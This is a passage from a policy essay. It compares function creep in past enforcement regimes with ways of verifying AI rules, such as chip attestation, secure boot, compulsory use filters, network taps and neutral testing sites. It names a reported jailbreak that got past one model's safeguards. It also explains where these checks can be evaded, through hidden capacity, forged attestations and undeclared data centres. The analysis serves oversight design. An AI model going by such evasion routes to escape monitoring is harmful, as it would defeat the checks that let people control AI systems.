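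The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, which may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Most dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses, so the treaty treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Because inspectors can't see a purpose, the treaty also lists specific chemicals and sets threshold amounts for them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A factory that handles more than a tonne of it a year must declare it, and one that handles more than ten tonnes must also accept inspections.

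Companies send their declarations to their own government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors make roughly 240 visits a year to chemical plants worldwide. They may interview staff, but managed access lets a site hide unrelated trade secrets while still showing that it complies. Staff can cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them.

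The treaty's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote. Scher points out that no government has used this right. A government that did would be publicly accusing another state, might reveal what its spies knew, and could expect a demand for a search in return. The search might also find nothing, since the accused government can delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. It could easily move a rack of chips in that time, though it might not be able to remove every trace of a nerve agent.

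No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has demanded a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so that power has clearly not spread, though it may not have achieved much either. Members didn't use it even when the OPCW doubted for about a decade that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons. In the 1998 law that implements the treaty, Congress made the United States harder to inspect by letting the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country.

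The OPCW did gain one important power, the authority to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators could originally establish only whether chemical weapons had been used there. In June 2018 member governments approved the change in an open vote, 82 to 24, over Russia's objection that the treaty gave the organisation no such role. The new power served the treaty's original purpose.

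### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

Each member must also make chemical weapons a crime at home, and the American law reached much further than anyone had in mind. According to the American Society of International Law, a Pennsylvania microbiologist named Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the property of her husband's mistress. The woman suffered a minor burn, which SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States* describes as "easily treated with water". Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault, but federal prosecutors charged her with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

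In June 2014 all nine justices of the US Supreme Court voted to reverse the conviction in *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice John Roberts began the opinion with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas, an injury far worse than the sore thumb in this case. He observed that on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. The majority held that if Congress had meant to intrude so deeply on the states' responsibility for ordinary crime, it would have said so more clearly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish Bond at all.

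The case is a clear example of function creep with a clear remedy, but the significance of both is easy to overstate. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that prosecutors bring few cases under this statute, so there were not many for the Court to stop. The remedy also came about seven years after the first charges. And the Court was protecting Pennsylvania's authority more than Bond's liberty, since the state could have punished her all along.

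Similar reasoning might do little to protect someone charged under an AI statute. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court did not consider whether Congress could have relied on its power over interstate commerce. That power would be the obvious basis for an AI law, since AI is mostly a commercial product sold across state lines. A narrow definition in the statute would be a better safeguard.

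### How bank reporting grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 comes closest to what critics of AI limits fear. Congress worried about Americans hiding money in secret foreign accounts and criminals dealing in cash. It required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000, reasoning that this information would be highly useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory" investigations.

The powers then grew. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a crime. Since 1996 banks have had to file suspicious-activity reports on transactions of $5,000 or more that seem to involve a crime, and they are forbidden to tell the customer. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required banks to verify their customers' identities and added intelligence work against terrorism to the Act's purposes. The duties now also apply to casinos, stockbrokers and money-transfer shops, among others.

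Banks filed roughly 80,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1997. The Treasury bureau that collects them, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), received about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, along with 20.8 million cash reports, for a combined total of about 70,000 reports a day.

Some of this growth happened without anyone deciding on it. The cash threshold stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century, while prices rose about eightfold. A sum that would have bought a small house in parts of the United States in 1970 now buys a used car, so the law covers far more ordinary transactions than it did at first. In much the same way, a fixed limit on computing would cover more ordinary uses as chips became cheaper.

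Officials have also lowered the threshold deliberately. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money-service businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, citing drug cartels. Several businesses sued, judges blocked the order for some of them, and FinCEN later raised the figure to $1,000.

The reports do help the police. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72 percent had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, asked 19 of its members how often the authorities followed up on a suspicious-activity report. The median answer in 2018 was 4 percent. Both figures can be true because an investigator may search the database years later without contacting the bank.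 Neither figure measures how many crimes the system prevents. The database is useful to investigators largely because it keeps reports on millions of people whom nobody is investigating at the time, which is also the main objection to it.

The best-documented misuse involved people who broke the reporting rule and no other law. Anyone who splits up deposits to stay below $10,000 commits an offence called structuring, which Congress created to stop criminals from dodging the reports. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this law to seize the bank accounts of small businesses. In 2013 it took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had not been charged with any crime. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of these cases in 2017. Where the source of the money was clear, about nine in ten businesses had earned it legally.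 The IRS had restricted these seizures in 2014 after press coverage, and Congress limited them by law in 2019.

Critics also accuse officials of using banks to look for political opponents. In 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee reported that after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, FinCEN had circulated material suggesting that banks search payment messages for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump". The report is partisan, and investigating a violent attack is ordinary police work, but a search for those words would mostly find people who had done nothing except support a candidate.

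Courts have done little to restrain the system as a whole, partly because American constitutional law gives customers little protection for records that a bank holds. The subjects of suspicious-activity reports usually never learn that the reports exist, and resistance has worked better where the people affected knew about the burden. A law passed in 2021, for example, would have made about 32 million companies report their real owners to FinCEN. After lawsuits and complaints from small businesses, the Treasury exempted all American companies in March 2025.

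### The retreat on encryption

The US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required companies to get a licence to export it, so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. It generally granted licences only for weak products, with secret keys of no more than 40 bits, so Netscape made a strong version of its browser for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

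The government then tried to extend its access to domestic communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a key that could unlock them, and the police could obtain both halves with a court order. Use of the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could keep the encryption while disabling the police's access.

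The export limit also made less technical sense as computers became able to break the keys it allowed. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours by trying possible values on some 250 ordinary workstations. The government had by then begun to permit 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

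The criminal investigation that Kapoor and Narayanan mention in their Knight Institute essay concerned Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, his supporters published the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. The court then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the judges decided it.

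Software companies had by then complained for years that they were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell strong encryption. Their complaints probably mattered at least as much as the constitutional argument. A law limiting AI would also have rich opponents, so a similar retreat is possible. However, the largest AI companies might prefer to keep rules that burden their smaller rivals more than themselves.

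Even this retreat was incomplete. In 1994 Congress made telephone companies build their networks so that the police could tap them with a court order, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet calls. Thirty years after the law passed, hackers linked to China broke into American phone companies and copied some of the information that the police had requested under court orders. In 2015, long after the export rules had gone, researchers found that roughly a third of encrypted websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

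### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government relaxed its rules on encryption in 2000 but kept the export licensing system. Under that system, the Commerce Department can send a single company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. In 2022 the department used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

Dodge and Hochberg complain about a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic, dated 12 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, wherever located, could have access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working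 in the United States. The company could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting past those safeguards to reach Mythos's abilities. Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, so the government had a serious reason to worry about who could use it. Anthropic plays down the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

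According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers Commerce's use of both unprecedented. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Congress did not think Commerce already had that power.

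Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects more specifically that letting a foreigner use Fable may not be an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers and never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. But the regulations do not count giving a customer the runnable version of a program as a release, even though programmers can work out the source code from it.

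The law may be less one-sided than this suggests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible and the facts murky. He has also raised the possibility that some individual answers are controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop a restricted item. That theory would apply more readily to an AI that writes attack software than to one that drafts emails. But the letter applied to both models as a whole and did not name any restricted item they could help someone develop.

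Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued on 23 June because it had lost access to Fable overnight. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Legion then dropped its case, so no court decided who was right (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion's chief executive had told reporters that nothing would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). The withdrawal did not resolve that concern, because Commerce did not give up its claim that it may issue such an order.

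The government also got commitments from Anthropic. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick lists them. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future ones, and tell the government about "any malicious activity". The last commitment could turn an export rule into a source of information about users, depending on how much detail the company passes on. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any published order. It might have done so anyway, but it had just seen the government put export controls on Anthropic's best models.

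Whether this was function creep depends on how one describes the purpose. Keeping a hacking tool away from hostile intelligence services fits the regulation's purpose, but cutting off a Canadian programmer at a legal software company or gaining a say in future releases does not.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, widened its chip controls through an ordinary published rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies had been able to avoid the limits on chip sales by renting computers in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides a company based in China, or in certain other countries,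 with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the capacity of about 760 H100s.

Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' identities and owners. This brings to the computing industry the customer identification that Congress imposed on banks to catch criminals. The requirement is much narrower there so far, because the rule concerns large corporate customers and contains no general duty to report suspicious ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the same rule abolished a Biden-era control on model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. The department can still send a letter without that written control.

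### Why the test ban left out underground tests

A government that dislikes intrusive enforcement can also choose a narrower rule. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would require an on-site inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and on the Soviet side how much opportunity for spying, rather than a scientific calculation.

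They also disagreed about how inspections would work and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory by sampling the air for fallout or watching from satellites. It left out underground tests and needed no inspectors.

The fear of spying was reasonable. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. Iraq had been hiding weapons programmes from the inspectors, but the eavesdropping went beyond the inspectors' mandate and gave other governments a reason to distrust inspections.

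The narrower treaty largely ended the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, which had most alarmed the public. It did much less to slow the arms race. The nuclear powers carried out more than a thousand further tests underground and kept developing new warheads. Inspections became acceptable as relations improved. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to allow measurements at each other's test sites so that they could ratify it.

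An AI treaty could make the same trade by covering only training runs in data centres large enough to be visible to satellites. It would spare researchers the interviews and small companies the searches in the MIRI draft, but it would also leave out the small experiments that produce many algorithmic improvements. A treaty meant to give governments warning of large projects could tolerate that gap, but if algorithms improve as quickly as the MIRI draft says, the gap would be too large for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from ever building a superintelligence.

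### What went with spread, and what with restraint

| Regime | What officials could reuse | Who could object | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations about factories | Governments and chemical companies | Little spread abroad, one overreach at home |
| Bank Secrecy Act | A permanent database about individuals | Banks, but rarely their customers | Steady growth, with a few retreats |
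| Encryption controls | Licensing power over software | Companies, researchers and users | Retreat within a decade |
| 2026 order to Anthropic | Licensing power over one company's models | The company and its customers | Rapid use on a new target, then withdrawal |
| 1963 test ban | Nothing inside the other country | Both governments, beforehand | No inspection power to spread |

The main difference between the bank reports and the other regimes is that the reports form a permanent collection of information about individuals. Once a report is in the database, an official can use it for another investigation with little effort and without the subject's knowledge. Each challenge inspection requires a new public accusation and a team of inspectors flown in. That difference would explain why officials found new uses for bank data but not for challenge inspections. It also suggests that an AI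 law is safer with a register of large chip clusters than with a store of customers' prompts, even if the same agency runs both.

Bond's prosecution and the order to Anthropic both relied on broad wording ("toxic chemical" and "foreign person", respectively) and on an official who could decide to apply it. Neither needed a standing database, so a database can't be the whole explanation, and restricting what the state knows would not have prevented either.

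Organised opposition also seems to matter. Software companies and business owners could see how the encryption rules and ownership reports, respectively, affected them. Bank customers can hardly campaign against reports they never hear about. But powerful opponents may settle for an exemption or a private deal, as Anthropic did when it agreed to help with future releases. Its customers regained access to the models, but there was no ruling to protect them if the same thing happened again.

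These cases are suggestive at best. They are famous, and cases become famous when something goes wrong or somebody wins a fight, while a licensing office that does its job quietly for fifty years gets little attention. Four of the five regimes created powers that could spread, and in two of them, the bank reports and the export controls on AI, the powers arguably did. Even if those four were a random sample of all enforcement regimes, two in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The cases are also mostly American, so they are weak evidence about countries where companies can't sue the government.

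The count of function creep cases also depends on how broadly a legislature defines a law's purpose at the start. Congress allowed bank reports to be used in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations from the beginning, so much of the later growth stayed within the original terms. If a law authorised monitoring "to make AI safe", hardly any later use of the data would count as function creep, because almost any use would fit that purpose.

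## Technical checks that reveal little beyond compliance

Officials found new uses for bank reports because the reports were already in a database. A check on AI could avoid this problem if it never produced one. The inspector would learn whether a company had followed a rule and as little else as possible. For example, an inspector might learn that a data centre ran only approved models last month, but not who the users were or what they typed.

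A bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler learn whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing anything about the clothes or letters inside. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to illustrate structured transparency. A system is structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces a prior decision about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with the knowledge. The paper divides this task into five components, which the table applies to a company that hosts a chatbot.

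| Component | What it means | In a check on a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | A test runs on users' prompts, but nobody reads them |
| Output privacy | Whoever gets the result cannot work back to the inputs | A monthly total does not show what any one user asked |
| Input verification | The information really comes from the stated source | The company cannot substitute a cleaned-up set of prompts |
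| Output verification | The processing really happened as agreed | The company cannot skip the test and report a pass |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without authority | The regulator cannot quietly add a second test |

Privacy and verification are hard to combine. A customer who shows her driving licence to enter a bar proves her age but also reveals everything else on the card. She can't cut out her date of birth and show only that, because nobody would trust it. The usual solution is to let an auditor see everything, but then someone has to oversee the auditor. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can often separate the one relevant fact from the rest, so that auditors can check information without having access to it.

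### How a chip shows what it is running

The technique closest to everyday use relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at MIRI, explains how a chip with a TEE can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. In simplified form, the check works like this:

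1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine one.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. This is a short string of characters that depends on the whole program, so changing one line of code produces a completely different fingerprint. The chip stores it in a record that later software cannot rewrite.
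3. A verifier sends the chip a random number and asks for an attestation. The chip signs a statement that contains both the fingerprint and the number. The operator can't reuse a statement from last week, because it would contain the wrong number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.
5. If the fingerprint is on the list, the user's device opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The user can now send a prompt that the operator of the machine can't read.

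The verifier, which could be a regulator, never handles a prompt. The app on a user's phone can run almost the same check before it sends anything. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI services designed this way, because some customers want proof that a company can't read their conversations. Gloria Z hopes regulators could build on this equipment instead of persuading companies to install something that earns them no money.

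A matching fingerprint shows only that the program is identical to one on the list. The match is useful only if someone has read that program's source code, confirmed that the code produces the program, and judged it acceptable. The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the program's behavior, including its settings. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and found that gaps in this coverage were a major source of weaknesses.

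### Approved models and compulsory filters

An attestation alone doesn't stop anyone from running a forbidden program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how a second feature, secure boot, could prevent this. A chip with secure boot starts only if its basic system software carries an approved signature. That software could then refuse to load any model whose fingerprint is missing from the list.

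A law could use a list of approved models to confine a data centre to narrow AI. If the list contained only models for protein structures, weather and medical scans, the owner could not secretly run a chatbot on the same chips. The chips still couldn't distinguish one kind of arithmetic from another, but as with Doctorow's games console, this wouldn't matter because people would have sorted the models beforehand.

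The sorting could take a lot of work because each new version of a model has a new fingerprint. A company that retrains its weather model every week would need 52 approvals a year, unless officials approved its training method once and trusted the company with later versions.

For a general-purpose model, the list could contain only programs that include a use filter. The filter would run each prompt through a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden requests, before the main model could answer. Removing the filter would change the program's fingerprint, so an auditor could confirm that the filter applies to every user without reading any conversations. Gloria Z suggests that flagged prompts could go to a second private system, which would decide how to handle them under its own published rules.

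The same approach could help enforce age limits, such as the Texas rule on parental consent. An independent identity checker could issue a cryptographic proof that a user is over 18, and the chatbot company could accept it without learning the user's name. The identity checker would still know who its customers are, but it wouldn't need to know what they ask a chatbot.

If a filter just refuses forbidden requests, the state learns nothing, but a filter that forwards the conversation to the police is a surveillance system. Attestation would be equally valid for both, so outsiders can tell them apart only if they can inspect the program. Filters also make mistakes, and when only the user can read the prompts, nobody else will notice an unfair refusal unless the user complains and shows someone the conversation.

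*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, mentions an existing limit that works without reporting any information. Consumer GPS receivers have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide a ballistic missile. The limit is easy to build in because a receiver already calculates its speed and altitude. An AI model has no comparable measurement of its user's intent, so a use filter has to estimate it from the words.

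### Proofs that need no trusted chip

An attestation gives little assurance to someone who doesn't trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it relies on mathematics. It convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Ben soon becomes convinced that the balls have different colours, but still doesn't know which is red.

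Similarly, an AI company could prove that a particular answer came from an approved model without revealing the model's weights. But according to Gloria Z, producing such a proof slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. If it were a thousand times slower, an answer that now takes two seconds would take about 33 minutes. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, also requires heavy computation, even for fairly simple tasks.

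A proof that one computation took place also doesn't rule out others. A data centre could prove that a million answers came from an approved model while using its remaining chips for something else. For now, zero-knowledge proofs seem most useful for proving small facts, such as a user's age. Harack and colleagues still want research on them to continue, because a large improvement could change which AI agreements are possible.

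### Devices on the cables

If a regulator relies on attestation, the same chip has to do the AI work and report on it. Baker and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, because manufacturers design AI chips mainly for speed and often sacrifice security for it. They also consider separate devices, then, which manufacturers could design for security alone.

One such device is a network tap, which records a random sample of the data passing between chips. Another computer then checks whether the sample fits the work the company has declared. Training sends so much data between chips that a large run would be hard to hide from a tap.

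Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a related family of proposals. Early versions put a whole server into a tamper-proof enclosure that would lock the chips if they broke a rule. More recent versions also use network taps to monitor what the chips are doing. A cheaper enclosure might only be tamper-evident, so that inspectors who visit a random sample can see whether anyone has opened one.

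A tap handles the data itself, which may include users' prompts, so it could easily be used for spying. Harack and colleagues suggest that the company keep the full record and the inspector receive only fingerprints of the data, known as cryptographic commitments. These reveal nothing readable, but they prevent the company from altering the record later without the inspector noticing.

The company also needs to be sure the tap contains no hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, public design, take some of the taps apart, and physically limit how much data can leave them. Companies could add some taps to existing machines, but the most thorough ones would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips, much of which is proprietary.

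Power meters and other simple sensors are a cruder option. If the chips use far more electricity than the declared work requires, they are probably doing something else as well. But detailed power readings can reveal much more than this. Trask and colleagues note that readings from a household's smart electricity meter can even show which television channel is on. An inspector who needs only a monthly total for a data centre should therefore not get readings for every second.

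### Rerunning the work in a data centre both sides trust

Commitments become useful when someone compares them with the real data. Harack and colleagues would do this in a neutral data centre that both sides help build and monitor. In outline, a company would train its model in its own data centre while the inspector collects commitments. The company would then send the full record, encrypted, to the neutral site, where software would confirm that it matches the commitments and run the inspector's tests. Only the results would leave the site, and both sides would check that the software deletes the data.

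The company never has to show its model to the inspector, and the inspector can keep the tests secret so the company can't prepare for them. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which each side guards against the other. The inspector supplies the chips and makes sure nobody interferes with them. The company controls the doors and cables, so it can limit how much information gets out.

One of the tests would be to rerun part of the work and see whether the result comes out approximately the same. This takes much less computation than one might expect. Suppose that a company has falsified 1 percent of a million segments of work. An inspector who reruns 300 segments chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false segment, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That is 0.03 percent of the work. If the company has falsified only 0.1 percent of the segments, the chance falls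 to 26 percent, and the inspector would need to rerun about 3,000 segments to get back to 95 percent. (This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. A determined cheat might fabricate convincing records, which would require further tests.)

Limiting the results to a yes or a no protects the company's model well, because the answer contains one bit of information, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion. But even one bit can reveal a secret. Harack and colleagues imagine an inspector who secretly tests whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The answer would tell an enemy whether to paint that pattern on its tanks. The inspector would be using the inspection to spy, much like using the weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the army.

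Someone therefore has to check the inspector's tests, and that check may itself need checking. Harack and colleagues, who don't claim to have solved this problem, suggest giving neutral countries more access than either side has, or using public software to check whether the secret tests work as described. These measures would make abuse harder but wouldn't rule it out.

Parts of this procedure already exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The tests used the confidential computing features of existing chips, which rely on TEEs. The parties in that pilot cooperated, so it is weak evidence of how the system would hold up against a government trying to cheat.

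### Which rules could be checked, and when

Harack and colleagues estimate which international agreements governments could verify today, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
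| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting AI emergencies in computers and responding | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row matters most for limiting AI to specific tasks. One estimate is that a crash programme could cover a small number of important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Separate devices such as taps might be ready within months, but new security features inside chips would take several years to design and spread.

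These forecasts are deliberately cautious in some ways. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies will use AI for secret work. But the forecasts depend on the neutral data centre, and Harack and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one that is secure enough, so the "yes" for data centres is a reasonable hope but not yet something engineers can schedule.

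Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, give no dates for the technical methods. They divide the problem into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

- The company really did the computations it declared.
- Those computations followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no large amount of other work.
- There are no large undeclared data centres.

A cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so excellent attestation can't make up for a poor search. If an inspector would catch a violation of any of the first three claims 95 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20 percent of the time, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre and have an 80 percent chance of success.

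Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually build six largely separate layers of checks, three technical and three based on people, such as whistleblowers. The people-based layers could start with little preparation, but the technical ones could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems. They report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms. Even the higher total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 470 H100s at $30,000 each, which is very little funding for technology that governments might have to trust with their security.

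Both groups write mainly about treaties, where the inspector must assume that a rival government, its chip makers and its cloud companies may be working together. A domestic regulator usually faces an easier problem. A hospital or chatbot company in France can't make Nvidia issue false certificates, so a French regulator could probably use attestation well before American and Chinese inspectors could rely on it. Harack and colleagues add that a domestic regulator could build a "neutral" testing site and let industry and civil liberties groups verify that the site can't expose private data.

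### Rules that are hard to check

Weapons are the hardest case in the Oxford report. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defend against it, so armies don't want inspectors near their weapons. Even if an inspector could confirm that a drone contains an approved model, its owner could install different software the next day. Showing that soldiers used the weapon lawfully is harder still. Harack and colleagues discuss logs that a neutral body could examine later, perhaps years after the fighting, but they doubt that governments would accept even this. Dropping the military exemptions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention would not remove these obstacles.

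The procedure in the neutral data centre also can't by itself cover a model that uses the internet or other outside tools, because relevant information enters and leaves while the model works. This is a large gap, since many ordinary civilian AI products now search the web or operate other programs.

Software must also be able to test the rule. A computer can check whether a company trained a model on medical images or used more than a certain number of operations, but it can't easily check whether an employer relied too heavily on a model's advice when dismissing someone, because much of the evidence is in the employer's head. These techniques are therefore better suited to limits on models and computation than to most use bans. They work for a use ban only if the forbidden purpose is visible in the prompts or the data.

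### Hardware that outsiders can't fully inspect

Every technical check relies on equipment. An outsider can read a program's source code, but can hardly confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Harack and colleagues point out that inspecting a modern chip by taking it apart destroys it, so inspectors could examine only a sample.

Security features in current chips also have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. That number may partly reflect careful searching, but some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

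Gloria Z thinks enough testing and more open designs could fix most of these security flaws. Several projects already publish designs for security chips, and some of those chips are in commercial products. She sees dependence on the manufacturer as a harder problem. Whoever controls the manufacturer's keys could produce a valid attestation for software that no chip is running.

A government that could force a domestic chip maker to hand over its keys could make a machine that records conversations look like one that doesn't. Foreign governments would worry about this, and citizens should too, because the same government might be promising them that its AI rules involve no surveillance. Requiring signatures from several manufacturers in different countries would reduce this risk but make the machines more complicated.

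### Chips that nobody has declared

An attestation describes one program, and the same machine may be running others. Gloria Z calculates that in a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, an unattested 1 percent of the capacity would be enough to reach the MIRI draft's forbidden level of training in about 100 days. Inspectors can account for more of the capacity by comparing attestations with power use and network traffic, but she knows of no settled method for accounting for all of it.

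Chips outside declared data centres send no attestations, so inspectors would still need the police methods in the MIRI draft to find them.

Technical checks mostly do not cover small-scale computing. Baker and colleagues consider only rules for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They leave out smaller uses partly because checking them would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and they note that this exclusion could be seen as protection against government overreach. The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit of 16 chips.

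Attestation could still protect many people. Most chatbot users send their prompts to large data centres, where these checks could work. If a law requires such services to run a filter, attesting that the filter is running is much less intrusive than having a regulator read samples of conversations. The system would not cover people who run published models at home, or anyone who wanted to avoid it.

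Models whose weights are still secret are a partial exception. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips with the right security features can unlock them. The model could then run in many places, even on a small scale, without escaping the rules. This would work only if nobody ever leaked an unencrypted copy.

### Who decides what may run

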